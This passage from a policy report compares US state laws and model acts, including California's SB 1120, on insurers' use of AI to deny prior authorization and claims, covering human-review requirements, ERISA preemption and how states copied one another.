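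The laws differ in which technologies they cover. California and Maryland cover any "software tool". Alabama covers only systems that can improve from experience without significant human oversight, and Washington covers only machine learning and related technologies. A fixed set of rules that flagged claims for bulk denial would probably fall outside Alabama's and Washington's definitions, though both states separately require a clinician to make prior authorization denials.

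Some of the laws regulate the review as well as the signature, which is the best reply to the objection. California and Washington require the clinician to consider the patient's history, and Arizona and Utah require independent medical judgment. A physician who signs denials in bulk without looking at the cases violates these rules, so the signature doesn't protect the insurer if the practice is discovered.

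It is hard to establish how a reviewer handled a case. None of the five laws sets a minimum review time or requires the reviewer to record what she read. Audits could help if an insurer's system logs when a reviewer opens a file, but HB 2175 gives Arizona's regulator no new audit power. Since September 2025, Arizona has also no longer required the medical director to sign a written denial of prior authorization, although the insurer must keep an internal record of who was responsible, according to ResourcePro's *Arizona Clarifies 2025 Health Insurance Denial Rules*.

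A Pennsylvania bill, still pending in July 2026, would deal with the problem more directly. Dankwa reports that it would require the provider to review the patient's records, document the assessment and exercise judgment independent of the AI's recommendation. A busy reviewer could still paste in a standard paragraph, but a regulator could at least compare it with the patient's record.

### Patients outside the laws' reach

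The result for the woman with the broken hip changes if her employer self-insures. ERISA overrides state laws that relate to employee benefit plans, except laws that regulate insurance, so a state can regulate a policy that an employer buys from an insurer. But ERISA also bars states from treating a self-insured plan as an insurer, so the exception doesn't cover those plans.

Many of these employers hire an insurance company to run the plan. An employee might have the same insurer's name on her card as her neighbor, and the same medical director might sign the same denial on the advice of the same software. Her neighbor could complain to the state regulator under these laws, but she probably could not. States could not solve this by drafting their laws better, because the obstacle is federal law.

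Nebraska's act extends its section on biomarker tests to self-funded plans "to the extent not preempted by federal law". That clause adds only the self-funded plans that ERISA leaves to the states, such as those of state and local governments. The act's AI section has no such clause. Illinois expressly excluded self-insured ERISA plans from its downcoding law, according to RISE Health.

Medicare Advantage patients are also outside these state laws, for the reason the Minnesota court gave in the UnitedHealth case, but they have similar federal protections. Besides the duty to judge each patient individually, federal rules in effect since 2024 require a clinician to review denials, as RISE Health notes. In its rule for 2026, the federal Medicare agency declined to add further requirements for AI. If the woman with the broken hip were 80 and in a Medicare Advantage plan, a denial signed in seconds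 might well be unlawful, but the federal agency would have to act on it, because her state's insurance commissioner could not enforce the state's AI law for her.

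## Did other states copy California?

Maryland very probably copied SB 1120, since its 2025 law repeats most of the California law's list of standards. Alabama and Washington reused parts of that list in 2026, and Nebraska seems to have borrowed one phrase. Arizona and Texas developed their rules independently of SB 1120, and a national council of insurance legislators worked from a failed Florida bill instead.

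### Who called it a model

Becker was promoting SB 1120 outside California before it took effect. According to Politico's *Regulating AI in prior authorization* (2024), his office had spoken with congressional offices by early December 2024 about a federal bill that would mirror the law. Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, said the House task force on AI had discussed it. But he wanted to see its effects first, particularly on costs. If the results were good, he told Politico, "it could be a model nationwide or in the other 49 states".

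"There are 19 states now looking at similar laws," Becker told Macasero (2025) a month later in *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health*. He called setting a national model "just as important" as helping Californians. Becker had an obvious interest in making these claims, and the 19 states may include some whose legislators wrote their bills independently of California's.

The Academy of Managed Care Pharmacy, a professional association for people who manage insurers' drug benefits, made a stronger claim in June 2025. Its *State Legislative Update* (2025) described bills that require human oversight of insurers' reviews as "modeled after California SB 1120". The academy was tracking 96 bills on AI and health in 32 states, but it gave no evidence about what the drafters of any particular bill had used as a model. It discussed two enacted laws of this type, Maryland's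 and Arizona's, and noted that Arizona's legislators had removed every reference to AI.

Pluribus News presented the 2025 laws as following a "first-in-the nation law" in California, which is a claim about timing. It listed Connecticut among the states that followed, but the bill Connecticut enacted does not address AI.

Patrick and Adamala (2025) gave the most enthusiastic description of SB 1120 in *Establishing a National Framework for AI-Influenced Health Insurance Coverage Decisions*, a memo to Congress in a Stanford student journal. They wrote that the law "offers a workable model" for federal rules. They credited it with making insurers disclose when they use algorithms, although California requires only a description in the insurer's written policies. They went beyond SB 1120 in proposing that each patient be told when software influenced a decision. They also proposed amending ERISA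 to cover self-insured plans, which only Congress can do.

### Was California first?

Illinois may have acted before California. The American Medical Association's *Model act on insurer's use of AI* (2025), a slide presentation to insurance legislators, lists a 2024 Illinois law, HB 2472, that allows only clinical peers to issue denials based on medical necessity. Illinois legislators normally finish their regular session by the end of May, and the governor then has up to about three months to act on bills. Unless HB 2472 passed in the short autumn session, it became law before Newsom signed SB 1120 on 28 September.

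It is less clear whether HB 2472 is a law about AI. The medical association's one-line summary doesn't mention software. But KFF put Illinois on its map of AI laws in April 2026, three months before the state passed its downcoding law, so KFF was presumably counting HB 2472, the 2024 law. If KFF left out Arizona because that state's law doesn't mention AI, the Illinois law presumably does. It is safer to call California the first state to ban software outright from denying care on grounds of medical necessity.

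Some legislators elsewhere had probably also started before California finished. On 31 December 2024, Bloomberg Government's *Outcry Over Insurer AI Use Energizes State Bids to Crack Down* reported that state legislators were "renewing efforts" to regulate insurers' AI, and named lawmakers in Georgia, New York and Pennsylvania who had already introduced bills. Georgia's legislature normally sits only from January to about the beginning of April, so the Georgia bill, which its author was reviving in December, was probably introduced before the California legislature's final vote in August. The same is likely for New York, where the session usually ends in June. Pennsylvania's legislature meets for most of the year, so the timing there is harder to guess.

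Another reason for the new bills, according to Bloomberg Government, was public anger at insurers after the killing of UnitedHealthcare executive Brian Thompson in December 2024. The outlet also reported that Becker was talking with other states about his law. Both probably influenced the bills, but a legislator who had filed a bill before August 2024 and refiled it after the killing did not need California for the idea.

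### The wording Maryland shares with California

Wording is better evidence of copying than dates are. The comparison of the enacted texts showed that Maryland's eleven standards closely match California's. But some of the overlap, such as the rules on group datasets and patient data, could have come from the federal sources that California also drew on.

California's and Maryland's laws both say that the AI tool must not "directly or indirectly cause harm", an unusual requirement for software, and must not "deny, delay or modify" health care services. Two legislatures would be unlikely to choose those phrases independently, along with nine or ten other matching standards, within a year of each other. The differences in Maryland's law also look like edits to an existing text, such as changing "periodically" to at least every quarter.

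The Arizona and Texas laws do not contain California's list of standards, and both states' bills started from rules worded differently from California's.

Legislators could also have copied an inaccurate description of SB 1120. Macasero and Palo Alto Online both wrongly reported that the law prohibits denials made on the "sole basis" of AI. A legislator who wanted to follow California but knew the law only from such reports would have drafted a sole-basis rule. This might explain why sole-basis bills were so common in 2025, though a sole-basis rule is also the easiest to think of and the easiest for insurers to accept.

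Physicians' organizations could also have spread the idea without states copying the text. The California Medical Association sponsored SB 1120, the American Medical Association backed it, and Arizona's physicians prompted their state's bill. Politico also reported that in October 2024 the American Medical Association's policymaking body adopted a similar position, that a doctor should review any denial AI recommends and that insurers should show their algorithms do not discriminate. In its 2025 presentation, the association asked for more than California requires: that the reviewing physician come from the specialty that usually manages the patient's condition.

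### Public Citizen's template

The consumer group Public Citizen turned SB 1120 into a model law, a template that legislators in any state can adapt. The group's *Model State Law Regulating the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* is undated but almost certainly later than August 2024, because it contains the ban on denials by software that the California legislature added to SB 1120 that month. The template is about a page long, and much of it matches California's law nearly word for word.

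| Subject | SB 1120 | Public Citizen's model |
|---|---|---|
| Patient information | Three kinds, "as applicable" | Kept |
| Group datasets | Not the sole basis | Kept |
| Criteria must comply with existing law | Yes | Dropped |
| Supplanting providers' decisions | Forbidden | Dropped |
| Unlawful discrimination | Forbidden | Dropped |
| Fair application | "Fairly and equitably" | "Fairly" |
| Consistent treatment across subscriber groups | No rule | Added |
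| Inspection | By state regulators | By the state health commissioner |
| Disclosure | In written policies | In written policies, or to the regulator and the public; must cover the degree of human review |
| Performance review | Periodic | Optional wording for at least every quarter |
| Patient data | Only for its intended and stated purpose | Dropped |
| Harm to the patient | Forbidden | Kept |
| Denials by software | Banned if based at least partly on medical necessity | Banned, with no mention of medical necessity |
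| Human decision | A clinician makes every "determination of medical necessity" | A clinician makes every "adverse determination" |

Dropping the discrimination clause makes little formal difference, because California's version only forbids what other laws already forbid. The new consistency clause partly overlaps with it, requiring an insurer to configure its tool so that patients with similar clinical presentations get the same decision, whichever employer or group they belong to. That would stop an insurer from making the software stricter for one employer's workers than for another's, but the tool could still treat a whole category of patients badly everywhere, for example by underestimating how long people with dementia need rehabilitation.

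Public Citizen's change in the last row of the table is an improvement. It reserves only adverse decisions for people, which removes the doubt that California's law leaves about automatic approvals.

The missing reference to medical necessity is riskier. In California, software may reject a request because the patient's policy has lapsed. The template does not define "adverse determination", so depending on how a court read the term, an insurer might need a physician to confirm that rejection.

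In a note to drafters, Public Citizen warns that words like "carrier" may leave out Medicaid and Medicare Advantage, so a bill may need extra language to cover them. For Medicare Advantage, that language would probably not overcome federal preemption.

Public Citizen's template also helps to trace the later laws. Maryland has rules on supplanting providers and on patient data, which the template omits, so Maryland's drafters must have had another source, most likely SB 1120 itself. Alabama has rules on discrimination and patient data, so its drafters did not work from the template alone either. Washington requires the clinician to decide by "reviewing and considering" the provider's recommendation. That phrase is in SB 1120 and the template but not in Maryland's HB 820, so Washington's drafters could have taken it from California's law directly or through the template.

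### Nebraska and the physicians' model

Nebraska based its law on the American Medical Association's model law, the *Ensuring Transparency in Prior Authorization Act* (2014), rather than on California's. The association has updated the model three times, most recently in 2025. The two acts have the same title and share some main rules. Both require a physician to make adverse determinations and a different physician to hear the appeal and consider the patient's medical records. Nebraska's version is less strict in places. It lets a clinical peer decide some requests, whereas the model calls for a physician in the relevant specialty with experience treating the condition.

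The association's model has no AI clause, so Nebraska's legislators got their AI section from somewhere else. The section's sole-basis rule applies to decisions to "deny, delay, or modify health care services", followed by "in whole or in part", as in SB 1120. Most likely, someone took California's ban and put "sole basis" in front of it, which removed most of its effect. The match is short, and both phrases are close to stock language in insurance law, so this is weaker evidence of copying than Maryland's list.

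The physicians' model reserves every adverse determination for a physician, so it would block most denials by software even without an AI clause. North Dakota's 2025 law works the same way. A legislature can therefore do much of what SB 1120 does by passing a strict general rule on who may deny care, without copying California.

States now have a second general template. In November 2025, the National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL), most of whose members sit on state legislatures' insurance committees, adopted its *Prior Authorization Reform Model Act* (2025). The American Medical Association's *State Advocacy Update* (2025) traces the model act to Walter Michel, a Mississippi state senator who had recently enacted a reform law there.

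### The model that came from Florida

NCOIL has also drafted a model law on AI, but it started from Florida's bills rather than California's law. The minutes of the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2025), a committee of state insurance regulators, list its source as SB 794 and HB 1555, the two Florida bills that failed in 2025. Assemblyman Erik Dilan of New York and Representative Forrest Bennett of Oklahoma sponsored the draft, which the council first discussed on 17 July 2025.

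NCOIL's *Model Act Regarding Insurers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers all kinds of insurance, including health, auto and home. It requires a "qualified human professional" to make any decision to deny a claim, in whole or in part. That person must first analyze the facts and the policy independently of any algorithm and check the accuracy of the algorithm's output. The draft also bars insurers from using an algorithm's output as the sole basis for a denial, but this adds little, because the software can hardly be the only ground for denying a claim that a person has analyzed independently.

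The draft protects patients less than SB 1120 in one important way. Its "qualified human professional" can be anyone with authority under the state's insurance code to adjust or deny the claim, even someone who is not a clinician. An adjuster with no medical training could refuse the rehabilitation stay for the woman with the broken hip, unless another state law required a physician. The draft also refers only to claims, so an insurer could argue that it does not apply to prior authorization.

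Unlike California's law, the draft requires the insurer to record the name and title of whoever denied the claim, the date and time, and the basis for the denial, including anything the algorithm contributed. Such a log could expose a reviewer who signed hundreds of denials in an hour. Each denial letter must also state that AI was not the sole basis for the decision. Patients will probably learn very little from that, since every insurer would print the same sentence on every letter.

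The industry opposed the draft from the start. The trade groups ACLI, AHIP, APCIA and NAMIC (2025) sent a joint letter the day before the July meeting, calling a model law premature and arguing that existing insurance law already applies regardless of the tool an insurer uses. They quoted NCOIL's own comment from two weeks earlier that AI was changing so fast that legislation "might be difficult to keep pace". The American Medical Association spoke in favor of a model law.

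The most useful objection came at the next meeting, on 14 November 2025. According to NCOIL's *Financial Services & Multi-Lines Issues Committee Draft Minutes* (2025), J.P. Wieske of the American InsurTech Council said that software now settles more than 90% of health claims in many cases. When a clinic sends the same bill twice, for example, the software rejects the duplicate. Under the draft, a person would have to analyze the duplicate first, which would add cost without protecting anyone. SB 1120 avoids this problem because its ban covers only decisions about medical necessity, where a clinician's judgment justifies the expense.

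Wieske also doubted that requiring a human reviewer would be enough, since the reviewer might deny a claim simply because the AI had. The InsurTech Council offered a rival model bill that would turn the regulators' 2023 bulletin into law. Insurers would have to test their systems, check them for bias and document the results, and regulators could inspect the work. Dilan was open to combining the two proposals.

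Miranda Motter of AHIP told the same meeting that health insurers do not use AI to deny prior authorization when there are clinical issues. If that is right, a ban like California's would change almost nothing for them, and AHIP's resistance is harder to understand. AHIP may object more to the standards and audits that come with such a ban, or to the prospect of each state defining AI differently. Motter stressed the need for uniform definitions.

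The committee did not vote on either proposal. In April 2026 it adopted NCOIL's *Resolution Affirming U.S. State-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Insurance* (2026), also sponsored by Dilan, which defends the states' authority over insurers' AI against Congress and the president. The resolution encourages states to legislate "in a principles-based manner" but does not mention the draft. The committee's papers for NCOIL's *2026 Summer Meeting* (2026) did not include the draft either. At that meeting, members heard presentations on AI and, according to NCOIL's closing announcement (2026), discussed the president's executive order. NCOIL's *2026 Annual National Meeting* (2026) lists the committee's next session for 21 November.

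State insurance regulators have not produced a model law on AI either. In September 2025, Colorado's commissioner, Michael Conway, urged his colleagues to start on one before other authorities stepped in, while Iowa's Doug Ommen thought it was premature (Hilton, 2025, *Regulators split as NAIC group weighs AI rules for insurers*). In August 2026, the regulators still had only their bulletin, according to S&P Global (2026).
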